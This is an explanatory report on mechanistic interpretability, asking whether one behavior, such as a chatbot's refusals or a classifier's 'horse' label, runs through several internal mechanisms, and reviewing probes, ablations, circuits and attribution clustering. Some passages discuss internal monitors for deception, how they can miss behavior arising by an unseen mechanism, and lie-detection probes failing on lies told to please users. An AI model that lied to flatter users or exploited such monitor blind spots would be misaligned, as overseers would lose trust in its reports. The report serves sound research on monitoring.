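# When one behavior runs through many different internal mechanisms

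## What does it mean for one behavior to have several mechanisms?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, sometimes refuse requests. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, to say which sport someone named Michael Batkin plays, and to get this afternoon's weather from an online service. Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, the model has no information about Batkin, and it has no connection to the weather service. The chatbot apologizes and declines each time. One process inside the network may have produced all three refusals, or each may have come from a different process.

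We can't tell from a model's replies alone how many mechanisms produce them. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted the grounds for refusal into 16 categories in two groups. Some refusals occur because the model should not comply (the law, privacy, dangerous information), others because it cannot (missing information, missing skills, no access to the service in question). They gave up on making the categories exclusive because one request can fall under several. For example, a text-only chatbot asked for a graphic image both should not and cannot make it. But the categories describe requests and replies, so a model might use one computation for all 16 or several for a single category.

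In this report, a behavior is a class of outputs that people group by an outside standard, such as "refuses" or "labels the image a horse". A mechanism is the internal computation that causes the output on a given input. Mechanistic heterogeneity means that one model produces the same behavior through different mechanisms on different inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these computations and try to work out what they do.

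### Inside the network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and another component processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the token's list. The list for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence but soon differs depending on whether "river" or "loan" came before. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. It uses these scores to pick one, adds it to the text and starts again.

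An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. If the list has 4,000 entries, it is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and inputs that the network processes similarly tend to produce nearby points.

A direction is a line in this space along which some property of the input or the upcoming output varies. Researchers often find one by subtracting averages. For refusal, they take the difference between the average activation on prompts the model refuses and the average on prompts it answers. How far a new activation lies along the line gives a score for the property.

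A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property. A linear probe multiplies the activation *x* by a learned list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and counts the property as present if *w · x + b* is positive. In an example similar to the weather request, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes on six models predicted, before each model began to answer, whether it would fail the task without a tool. Their AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, was 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed above 0.9 even where the model's own output gave no sign of the distinction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

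Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal state to find out what the model uses. In an ablation, they remove or replace part of that state and see what stops working. In steering, they add a direction to the activations to push the model toward a behavior.

A single activation mixes many properties, apparently because networks store more features than they have neurons. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation using only a few features from a large learned set. These learned features are called latents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers held a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the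 bridge. Researchers still disagree about whether latents in general match the features that a model itself uses.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on a set of inputs. One of the simplest completes repeated names. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and now reaches "Michael" again. An attention head in an early layer has already tagged "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". A head in a later layer finds the token with that tag and raises its score as the next token. Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it keeps when they switch off everything outside it.

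An internal monitor is a detector that reads activations while the model runs and flags signs of some behavior, such as deception. The simplest version is a probe with a threshold.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, may be a case of mechanistic heterogeneity. For most of a game, it keeps an internal record of where each disc is, and its legal moves depend on that record. When researchers altered the record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This dependence seems to weaken toward the end of a game. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who noticed this, suspect that a simpler rule of thumb is enough once few empty squares remain. If they are right, the model produces the same behavior, a legal move, by one mechanism in early positions and by another in late ones.

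A model can also run several mechanisms side by side on a single input. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at around 92 while others work out the last digit, and the combination gives 95. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes something similar when models recall paired items from a list. One process finds an item by its position in the list, one by the word paired with it, and one by a pointer to the item itself. To tell them apart, the researchers built pairs of inputs so that moving part of the internal state from one input to the other would make each process give a different answer. They found that the three processes add to and suppress one another, and that the position signal is fairly imprecise while the other two are precise.

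If a model adds numbers by combining several pathways, and the same mixture runs on every input, the mixture behaves like one composite mechanism, even though it is in a sense several mechanisms for one behavior. Whatever a researcher learns about it from one sum carries over to the next. The mixture becomes a case of heterogeneity only if its proportions shift, so that one pathway decides the answer on some inputs and a different pathway decides it on others.

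Comparisons between models answer yet another question. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) follows three older language models, Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, through 2,398 sentence openings and finds that they arrive at their top guesses by vastly different computations. That does not tell us whether any one of them changes its method from sentence to sentence. Variation between models and variation within a model can come apart, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) illustrates. It tracks how high the correct answer ranks after each layer when a model works in different languages. Within one model the curves for all languages look much alike; between models of different sizes they do not. (The likeness is suggestive at most, since two different methods could close in on an answer at the same pace.)

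Researchers can also count one mechanism twice because it has two descriptions. Early work on Othello-GPT looked for a record of black and white discs. Linear probes did badly at this, while more complex probes got the error rate as low as 1.7 percent, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and these recovered the board almost perfectly. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. Refusal may present a similar problem. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived eleven distinct directions from eleven sets of prompts, yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often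 the model refused.

### Where one looks, and how finely one counts

A network goes through at least three stages to refuse a request. It has to recognize something about the input, select a refusal, and produce the words of the apology. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of this path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused both to write the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement and to answer the question about Michael Batkin.

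For harmful requests, the researchers found features for particular dangers that feed into more general "harmful request" features, which cause a refusal. The question about Batkin involves a different mechanism. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, in some cases chess. This is good evidence that the features matter, but it covers only part of the computation. The interventions had to be strong to have an effect, and the tracing method, which works on an approximate copy of the model, gave a satisfying account of only about a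 quarter of the prompts they tried.

The two refusals answer different prompts but open with the same words, "I apologize", so something in the earliest layers has to differ, and the last step has to favor the same words. Whether the computation in between differs can depend on where one measures it. Joad and colleagues measured it at the token just before the reply, on the view that the model's response is settled by then. Someone who reads activations at the word "ammonia" could find a difference that has vanished by that point, and both descriptions of the model would be correct.

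The number of mechanisms also depends on how different two computations must be to count as separate. No two inputs produce exactly the same numbers, so under a strict enough standard every input has its own mechanism, while under a loose enough one the entire network is a single mechanism for everything it does. There may be no natural threshold between these extremes. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave models short lists of objects in boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and had them name the object in a given box. They extracted a separate circuit for each place in the list, from the first to the eighth. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 60 to 76 percent of the connections found in either of two circuits for neighboring places appeared in both. This share fell steadily with distance, down to 41 percent for the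 first and eighth places.

The overlap figures are compatible with eight mechanisms, two, or one that varies across inputs. It helps to ask what the count is for. Someone who wants to detect or block a behavior can treat two inputs as alike if any method that works on one also works on the other, and can ignore differences that never affect the result.

### Three candidate answers

The evidence on a given behavior could suggest one shared mechanism. The same computation would then produce all of the chatbot's refusals, whatever the reason for them, and ablating it would stop them all. The evidence could instead suggest separate mechanisms, in which case the chatbot could stop refusing harmful requests but still refuse unanswerable ones. Or it could suggest separate routes into a shared later stage. Damage to an early component would then stop only the refusals that pass through it, while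 damage to the later stage would stop every kind.

Real networks may not fit any of these from end to end. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, propose that a shared commitment to refuse forms first and that the specific reason for refusing takes shape only in the last layers. Lindsey and colleagues traced different routes from the input, so the computations might start separately, merge in the middle and separate again in the wording. The answer for refusal may not hold for image labels, arithmetic or deception.

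Which answer is right matters a good deal for internal monitors, because their builders can train them only on the examples of a behavior that they have. If the behavior can also arise through a mechanism missing from those examples, the monitor may miss it. For example, Son and colleagues trained a probe on refusals out of ignorance, and it distinguished safety refusals from harmless look-alikes with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent.

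## How can one tell whether two inputs use the same mechanism?

Researchers have five main tests. They can train a probe on one kind of input and test it on the other, or train a probe on each kind and compare the directions the two probes use. They can remove a part the network uses for one kind and check whether it gets worse at the other. They can find a circuit for one kind and run the other kind through it. They can also group inputs by which connections matter for each. None of these tests is conclusive on its own, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

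Suppose a network answers "yes" when feature *u* or feature *v* is on. For example, "yes" could be a refusal, where *u* might stand for a dangerous topic and *v* for an unfamiliar name. At an early layer, the network's activation is the pair (*u*, *v*). Inputs in family A have the activation (1, 0), inputs in family B have (0, 1), and negative inputs, which get a "no", have (0, 0). A later layer combines the two features into a number *r*, which is 1 if either feature is on and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" when *r* is 1. A and B therefore produce *r* through different features, but the computation after *r* is the same for both.

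### Probe transfer

A researcher trains a probe on the early layer to tell family A from the negatives. The feature *u* separates them, so it gets a positive weight. The feature *v* is 0 throughout the training data, so the data contain no information about how to weight it, and ordinary training leaves its weight at or near 0. The probe's score is then just *u*. It gives every family B input a 0, the same as every negative, so its AUROC on family B is 0.5.

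Families A and B have a direction in common. A probe trained on both learns *u + v*, which is 1 for all of A and B and 0 for the negatives, so its AUROC is 1. Training on A alone doesn't single out that direction, because other scores also separate A from the negatives perfectly. Two examples are *u + 5v* and *u − 5v*, which would have AUROCs of 1 and 0 respectively on B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, calls this underspecification, meaning that many models fit the same data equally well. A preference for small weights determines which one is chosen, but here it selects *u* rather than *u + v*.

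In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work on lie detection treated failed transfer as evidence against a general direction for truth. Their own probes often failed to transfer to lies told to please a user, but a probe trained on every kind of falsehood together did well on each kind.

A successful joint probe doesn't prove that the inputs share a mechanism either. At the early layer of the example, *u* and *v* are still separate numbers, and the probe adds them up. A real activation has thousands of entries, so a probe can easily add up signals that are barely related. Ying and colleagues found that steering a model along the general truth direction made its performance slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions improved it, so the model may not use the general direction at all.

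Successful transfer from A to B is better evidence, since the probe was not trained on B. The two families must share something that the negatives lack, though it could still be something irrelevant. If the A and B prompts were all longer than the negatives, a probe for length would transfer perfectly.

### Similarity of directions

Instead of testing one probe on the other family's inputs, researchers can compare the weights of two probes. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

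cos(*w*_A, *w*_B) = (*w*_A · *w*_B) / (|*w*_A| |*w*_B|)

The cosine between two probe directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, the A probe has weights (1, 0) and the B probe has weights (0, 1), so the cosine is 0.

Plain cosine counts every coordinate equally, including coordinates that hardly vary. Suppose the layer after the "or" holds *r* and a second number that never changes. One probe there has weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). They put all inputs in the same order, because the second number only adds a constant, yet their cosine is −0.8. The activations that Ying and colleagues studied had 8,192 coordinates but varied along fewer than 100 dimensions, so most of the weights in a probe had little effect on its scores. They used the Mahalanobis cosine instead:

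cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = (*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs. For the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) it is 1, as it should be.

The result depends on the test inputs. For the A and B probes at the early layer, an equal mixture of A, B and negatives gives −0.5, because *u* and *v* are never on together. With only B and negatives, *u* never varies, so the formula divides zero by zero. Adding a little independent noise to *u* makes the result about 0, which matches the AUROC of 0.5.

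In Ying and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer, so it is mostly another way of measuring transfer and has the same weaknesses. A high value shows that two probes score these inputs alike, but not that the model uses what they score. A low plain cosine is even weaker evidence about mechanism, because directions with low cosines can be nearly interchangeable, as Joad and colleagues' eleven refusal directions were.

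### Cross-ablation

In cross-ablation, a researcher finds a part that matters for family A and removes it while the network processes family B. Setting *u* to 0 turns every A input into (0, 0), and the answer changes to "no". The B inputs stay at (0, 1) and still get a "yes". So A's answers depend on *u* and B's do not. A probe could not have established this. Setting *r* to 0 stops the "yes" answers in both families. Both ablations are needed to show that the families share *r* but differ in whether they depend on *u*.

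If removing the part of the network that produces the behavior on input A also stops the behavior on input B, the two inputs may share that part, or the removal may have damaged the network in general. Researchers can check for general damage by removing a random direction of the same size and by testing whether the network still performs unrelated tasks well.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. On the input (1, 1), where both features are on, the "yes" remains if either *u* or *v* is removed alone, so a researcher who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Language models have backups of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect", in which redundant pathways compensate for an ablated part, and uses the term overdetermination for cases where several pathways are each sufficient. So if removing the part that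 A uses doesn't change the behavior on B, either B never used that part or something else compensated for it.

It helps to run the experiment backward, restoring parts to a corrupted run instead of removing them from a working one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to these methods, compares the two approaches. Starting from (0, 0), restoring either *u* or *v* brings back the "yes", so restoration finds both. If the network required *u and v*, removal would find both and restoring either one alone would do nothing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend the argument to whole circuits and point out that most circuit-finding methods rely on removal. Such methods tend to miss branches of an "or", which are the ones that matter for mechanistic heterogeneity.

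### Circuit transfer

The example network has three connections: *u* to *r*, *v* to *r*, and *r* to the answer. Family A needs the connection from *u* and the one to the answer. Family B needs the connection from *v* and the one to the answer. Researchers can run B through A's circuit and calculate its faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(G) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* measures performance, usually as the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit running, and ∅ is the model with everything switched off. To switch a component off, researchers typically replace its activation with the one from a similar prompt that has a different correct answer.

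Suppose *m* is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", and the replacement prompt is a negative. On family A, A's circuit scores (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. On family B, the connection from *v* is off, so the circuit outputs "no" and *f* is 0. In real models, *f* can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the model, or fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than having everything off.

The choice of replacement prompt matters. If the researcher had replaced B's activations with those from an A input, the answer would have been "yes" with everything on and with everything off, so the denominator would have been zero. A denominator close to zero is also a problem. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe one sentence for which *f* missed its ideal value of 1 by 0.27 with a 31-connection circuit and by around 80 with a larger circuit. They conclude that such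 extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a tiny number, not from a bad circuit.

Researchers also compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

*J* = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

In the example, the overlap is 1/3, since the circuits share one of three connections. Interpreting this number requires a baseline, such as the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Wu and colleagues studied models trained to keep most of their weights at zero. In the sparser models, circuits for different phrasings of a task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The greater overlap between phrasings therefore doesn't by itself show that they had come to share a mechanism.

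If each circuit works on the other family of inputs, the circuits are interchangeable for practical purposes. If neither does, that is good evidence for different mechanisms, provided the circuits are reliable. Often only one circuit works on the other's inputs. Suppose a researcher extracts a circuit from a half-and-half mixture of A and B. It contains all three connections and scores 1 on A, whereas A's circuit scores only 0.5 on the mixture. A one-way result like this may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap.

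The mixed circuit also shows that high faithfulness does not prove that inputs share a mechanism. It scores 1 on both families, so a researcher who had never separated them would report one faithful circuit for "yes". Rai and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, by mixing addition problems with the objects-in-boxes task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither worked on the other task. Yet a single circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The effect appeared in some mixtures but not all.

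### Clustering by attribution

All the tests so far require the researcher to know which inputs belong to A and which to B, but with real models that is usually what one wants to find out. One can instead compute how much each connection contributed to the answer on each input, called its attribution score, and then group inputs with similar patterns of scores. The quickest methods estimate these scores by multiplying the change in a connection's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

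With the three connections in the order *u* to *r*, *v* to *r*, and *r* to the answer, an A input has the pattern (1, 0, 1) and a B input has (0, 1, 1). A clustering algorithm set to find two groups recovers the families without labels.

A clustering algorithm set to produce two groups will produce them from almost any data. It might divide inputs by length, or A by how strongly *u* is on. For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses. They extract a circuit from each cluster, test which inputs it works on, and do the same with random groups of inputs. The clusters were most informative where circuits had failed to transfer in both directions. Elsewhere they were not consistently better than random groups.

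Finding no clusters is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because the attribution scores may be wrong. On the input (1, 1), a small change in *u* has no effect while *v* is on, and a small change in *v* has no effect while *u* is on. Both gradients are zero, so both connections get a score of zero even though at least one of them is needed. Chen and colleagues find that gradient methods based on removal miss every branch of an "or" like this one.

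### Several explanations can fit equally well

A network may not have one correct circuit for a behavior. On the input (1, 1), the circuit through *u* and the circuit through *v* each reproduce the answer perfectly, so two researchers could report different circuits for the same computation on the same input.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 consistent ways to assign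 logical operations to its neurons.

They also tried starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Of the 56 formulas they counted for "exclusive or", they tested two, and each matched the network perfectly in many different places. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations but did not eliminate the problem.

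The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help much, because many circuits can be equally small, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out an explanation.

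When many circuits explain a behavior equally well, finding different circuits for inputs A and B is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms, since both circuits could have been chosen arbitrarily from the same set. Transfer tests are less affected by this problem. If A's circuit works on B, the difference in appearance didn't matter. If it fails, the researcher can try other circuits that work equally well on A, and each further failure strengthens the case for separate mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, under which an explanation only has to predict and control the model's behavior.

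It may be possible to compare mechanisms without describing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each of two models by altering parts that don't affect the behavior, then check whether one model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. To calibrate the method, they hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. On a scale where 0 means easy to tell apart and 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. The method compares models rather than inputs, but few other methods have been tried on networks whose mechanisms are already known.

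### Interventions can create states that never occur

Ablation, steering and circuit tests all alter activations, and may produce activations that the network never produces by itself. Suppose a researcher steers family B by adding (1, 0), the difference between the average A input and the average negative. The result is (1, 1), which doesn't occur in any of the three families. If the network has a component that responds only when both features are on, steering activates it, and the resulting behavior is weak evidence of how the network handles A or B.

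Changing two inputs' activations in the same way can give the false impression that they use the same mechanism. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example with a network that assigns an input to a class if any of three hidden units is active. Natural members of the class activate either the first unit or the second, but never the third. The researchers add the average difference in activations between members and non-members to two inputs from outside the class. Both inputs switch into the class, as one would expect if this direction captured the mechanism, but one switches only because the third unit becomes active. When the researchers move the altered activation back into the range of natural ones, the effect disappears.

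The same paper measured three common intervention methods on real models and found that all three pushed activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers don't use the part that changed. It can also be harmless on the prompts a researcher tries but change the model's behavior on others.

This worry has shaped how researchers do ablations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes projects that replaced activations with zeros or an average, and a later objection that both methods take the model too far from activations that really occur. In the example, the average of *u* over equal numbers of A, B and negatives is 1/3, and no input has a *u* of 1/3. The remedy was to swap in the activation from another real input. This is better, but swapping one coordinate at a time can still produce a combination that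 never occurs. Taking *u* from an A input and *v* from a B input gives (1, 1) again. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions stray from real activations and repeat them in varied contexts. They also show that penalizing this departure can reduce the problem without loss of accuracy in one standard experiment, although a smaller departure can still activate a silent unit.

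### Controls, and agreement between tests

Some of these problems are fairly easy to remedy. One remedy is a noise floor, an estimate of how much a score varies when nothing of interest has changed. For each circuit and the type of prompt it came from, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of the test prompts and recorded the difference in faithfulness. They did this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. Half of the floors were under 5.6 percentage points, but the largest was 21.9. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the target's own circuit by more than the floor.

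This floor is probably too low, since it holds the circuit fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) resampled the data 100 times, searched for a new circuit each time, and found that small changes in data or settings could produce very different circuits. Such instability can be a sign of heterogeneity as well as noise. In an even mixture of A and B, removing *u* has an effect of 1 on the A inputs and 0 on the B inputs. A sample with a few more A inputs will rank *u* above *v*, and the next sample may reverse the order. Researchers can distinguish heterogeneity from noise by resampling within each family. If the circuits are stable within families but unstable in the mixture, noise doesn't fully explain the instability.

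A second remedy is to run the same analysis on something that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It proposes training probes on copies of a network with random weights and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

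where *B* is the number of copies. Twenty copies are enough for a *p* below 0.05. In one test, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model. At no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies. Those probes work because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and even a random network passes some of that on. The same could easily happen with a probe for refusal that transfers between two sets of prompts with similar vocabulary.

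Finally, researchers can look for agreement between tests, layer by layer. In the example the tests agree at each layer and give opposite answers at the two layers:

| Test | Before the "or" | After the "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on A, AUROC on B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain cosine of the A and B probes | 0 | 1 |
| Remove what A uses, then run B | B still gets "yes" | B gets "no" |
| Jaccard overlap of connections | 0 | 1 |
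| Groups found by attribution | two | one |

We would expect this pattern if separate routes led into a shared later stage. With a single mechanism, both columns would have the right-hand values, at least from the point where the network has recognized what matters in the input. With entirely separate mechanisms, both would have the left-hand values up to the final choice of words.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests are prone to different errors. Probe transfer and the Mahalanobis cosine measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement adds little. Circuits and clusters often come from the same attribution scores, so both will miss any branch that those scores miss. The evidence for separate mechanisms is much stronger when a probe fails to transfer between two families of inputs and ablating the components for either family stops the behavior in that family but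 not the other. A poorly chosen training set could explain the probe's failure, but not the ablation results.

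## Does an image classifier give the same label for the same reason?

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "horse" or "aeroplane" to photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier arrives at one label in several ways, and developed a method for finding those ways across a whole dataset. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.)

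The researchers studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 labels. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small patches of an image into a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. On "horse", the neural network scored 81.6 percent and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5 percent in average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. These scores gave no reason to think that the two recognized horses differently.

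### From pixels to clusters

The method begins with relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a label's score. To make one, the researchers start from the score for "horse" and work backward through the network. They divide the relevance *R_j* of each neuron *j* among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

*R_i* = Σ_j (*z_ij* / Σ_i′ *z_i′j*) *R_j*

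Here *z_ij* is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received 2 units from one neuron and 1 from another, those two get relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the original score. A similar procedure works for the Fisher vector classifier, though its maps are coarser.

Each map explains only one image, and inspecting thousands by eye is slow. Spectral relevance analysis sorts the maps into groups. The researchers compute a map for every image with a given label, shrink each map to a 20-by-20 grid, and link it to the few maps that resemble it most. If the maps fall into groups, each group will have many links within it and few to other groups.

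To count the groups, they record the links in a matrix *W*, where *w_ij* is 1 if maps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 if they are not. They then compute

*L* = *D* − *W*

where *D* is a diagonal matrix holding the number of links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of *L* that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. (Eigenvalues are a set of numbers that characterize a matrix.) Real groups usually have a few stray links, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. The values 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, for example, would suggest four groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and people look at the groups to see what the maps in each have in common. This is clustering by attribution, with pixels in place of connections.

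### Four strategies for "horse"

For the Fisher vector classifier, the analysis produced four groups of "horse" images. In one, the relevance was on the horse and its rider. In another, it was on wooden hurdles and other things seen at riding events. In the remaining two, one of portrait-format pictures and one of landscape-format pictures, it was on a source tag, a small line of text in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag, and apparently no one had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection as a benchmark.

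Lapuschkin and colleagues checked that the tag mattered by editing pictures. When they removed it from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer labeled the photograph a horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labeled the car a horse. Removing the tag made practically no difference to the neural network's output.

The four strategies belong to the older classifier. The neural network's "horse" maps formed a single cluster, with the relevance mostly on the animal and rider. Even in pictures of horses jumping hurdles, which the network recognized especially well, the relevance was on the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees, not the hurdle.

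It is also debatable whether there were four strategies. The analysis makes all maps the same shape before comparing them, so the same corner tag looks different in a tall picture than in a wide one, and the two tag groups could easily reflect one strategy. The classifier has only one mechanism in the sense that its last step is the same weighted sum for every picture, but the part of the sum that decides the label changes from picture to picture. The editing tests show that this matters, because someone who learned how the classifier handles untagged horses would not have predicted what it does with the car. This counts as heterogeneity if the standard is whether findings carry over from one input to another.

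### Aeroplanes and the edges of the picture

The neural network had several clusters for "aeroplane", and in one of them the relevance was at the top and bottom edges of the image. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had made each photograph square by copying its outermost pixels outward. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 labels by hand without noticing this.

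To test this, they filled the added area in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, a random uniform color less, and sky blue least. On pictures of other things, uniform bands of a suitable color raised the score. The effect was stronger for bands above and below the picture than at the sides, which makes sense, since a camera pointed at the sky leaves out roofs and trees.

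This is good evidence that the network uses the padding, but not that the padding alone decides the label for any large group of pictures. The researchers concluded that the network does not mainly depend on the padding to recognize aeroplanes. The padding may be one of several contributions to a score that also depends on the plane's shape, and its influence may vary from picture to picture.

### How reliable is the clustering?

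Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the method on networks where they knew what it should find. They trained small networks on sets of 1,000 images in which a misleading cue nearly always appeared with one label. In one set, the task was to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, and the smiling faces nearly always had a bolder watermark. They then checked whether the clusters separated images with the cue from images without it.

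The results were nearly perfect for a set of artificial images where the cue was background brightness, but much worse elsewhere. In one version of the face set, the method placed 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only 20 percent of them belonged there. Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups when the task was to recognize blond hair and the misleading cue was the person's gender.

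Even the good results took a lot of work. Clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups by themselves, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the data. The layer at which they measured relevance mattered more than any other setting, and the best layer differed between datasets. The researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know about the cue could have found the same groups.

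Some clusters followed features that the researchers had not planted. In a set of tissue images, a black bar covered part of a few pictures, and the method grouped pictures by whether they had it. In the hair set, it often grouped pictures by background color. Both features happened to correlate with one of the labels, and the networks may well have used them, so these clusters may not be mistakes.

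Delzer and Bender tested the method under harsher conditions than the original ones. In many of their sets, only about ten images broke the pattern, while hundreds followed it. The original source tag was either present or absent, and a fifth of the horse pictures had it. Delzer and Bender's findings weaken the evidence that the neural network had only one strategy for "horse", because the method can miss a second strategy if it is subtle or rare. The findings cast little doubt on the horse and aeroplane cases, which the editing tests support independently.

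### Pixels and computations

A more basic objection to this kind of evidence is that a relevance map shows which pixels mattered, but not how the classifier used them. Two images can have similar maps even if the classifier processes them differently, or different maps even if it processes them the same way.

Suppose a network recognizes one animal by the color of its coat and another by the texture. Both relevance maps highlight the coat, so they look alike even though the network relies on different features. If one picture has a horse on the left and another has a horse on the right, their maps differ. But a convolutional network, the most common kind of image classifier in 2019, applies the same filters at every position, so the computation may be identical apart from its location. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that a complete explanation would trace the whole causal chain from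 input to output, which no method available to them could do.

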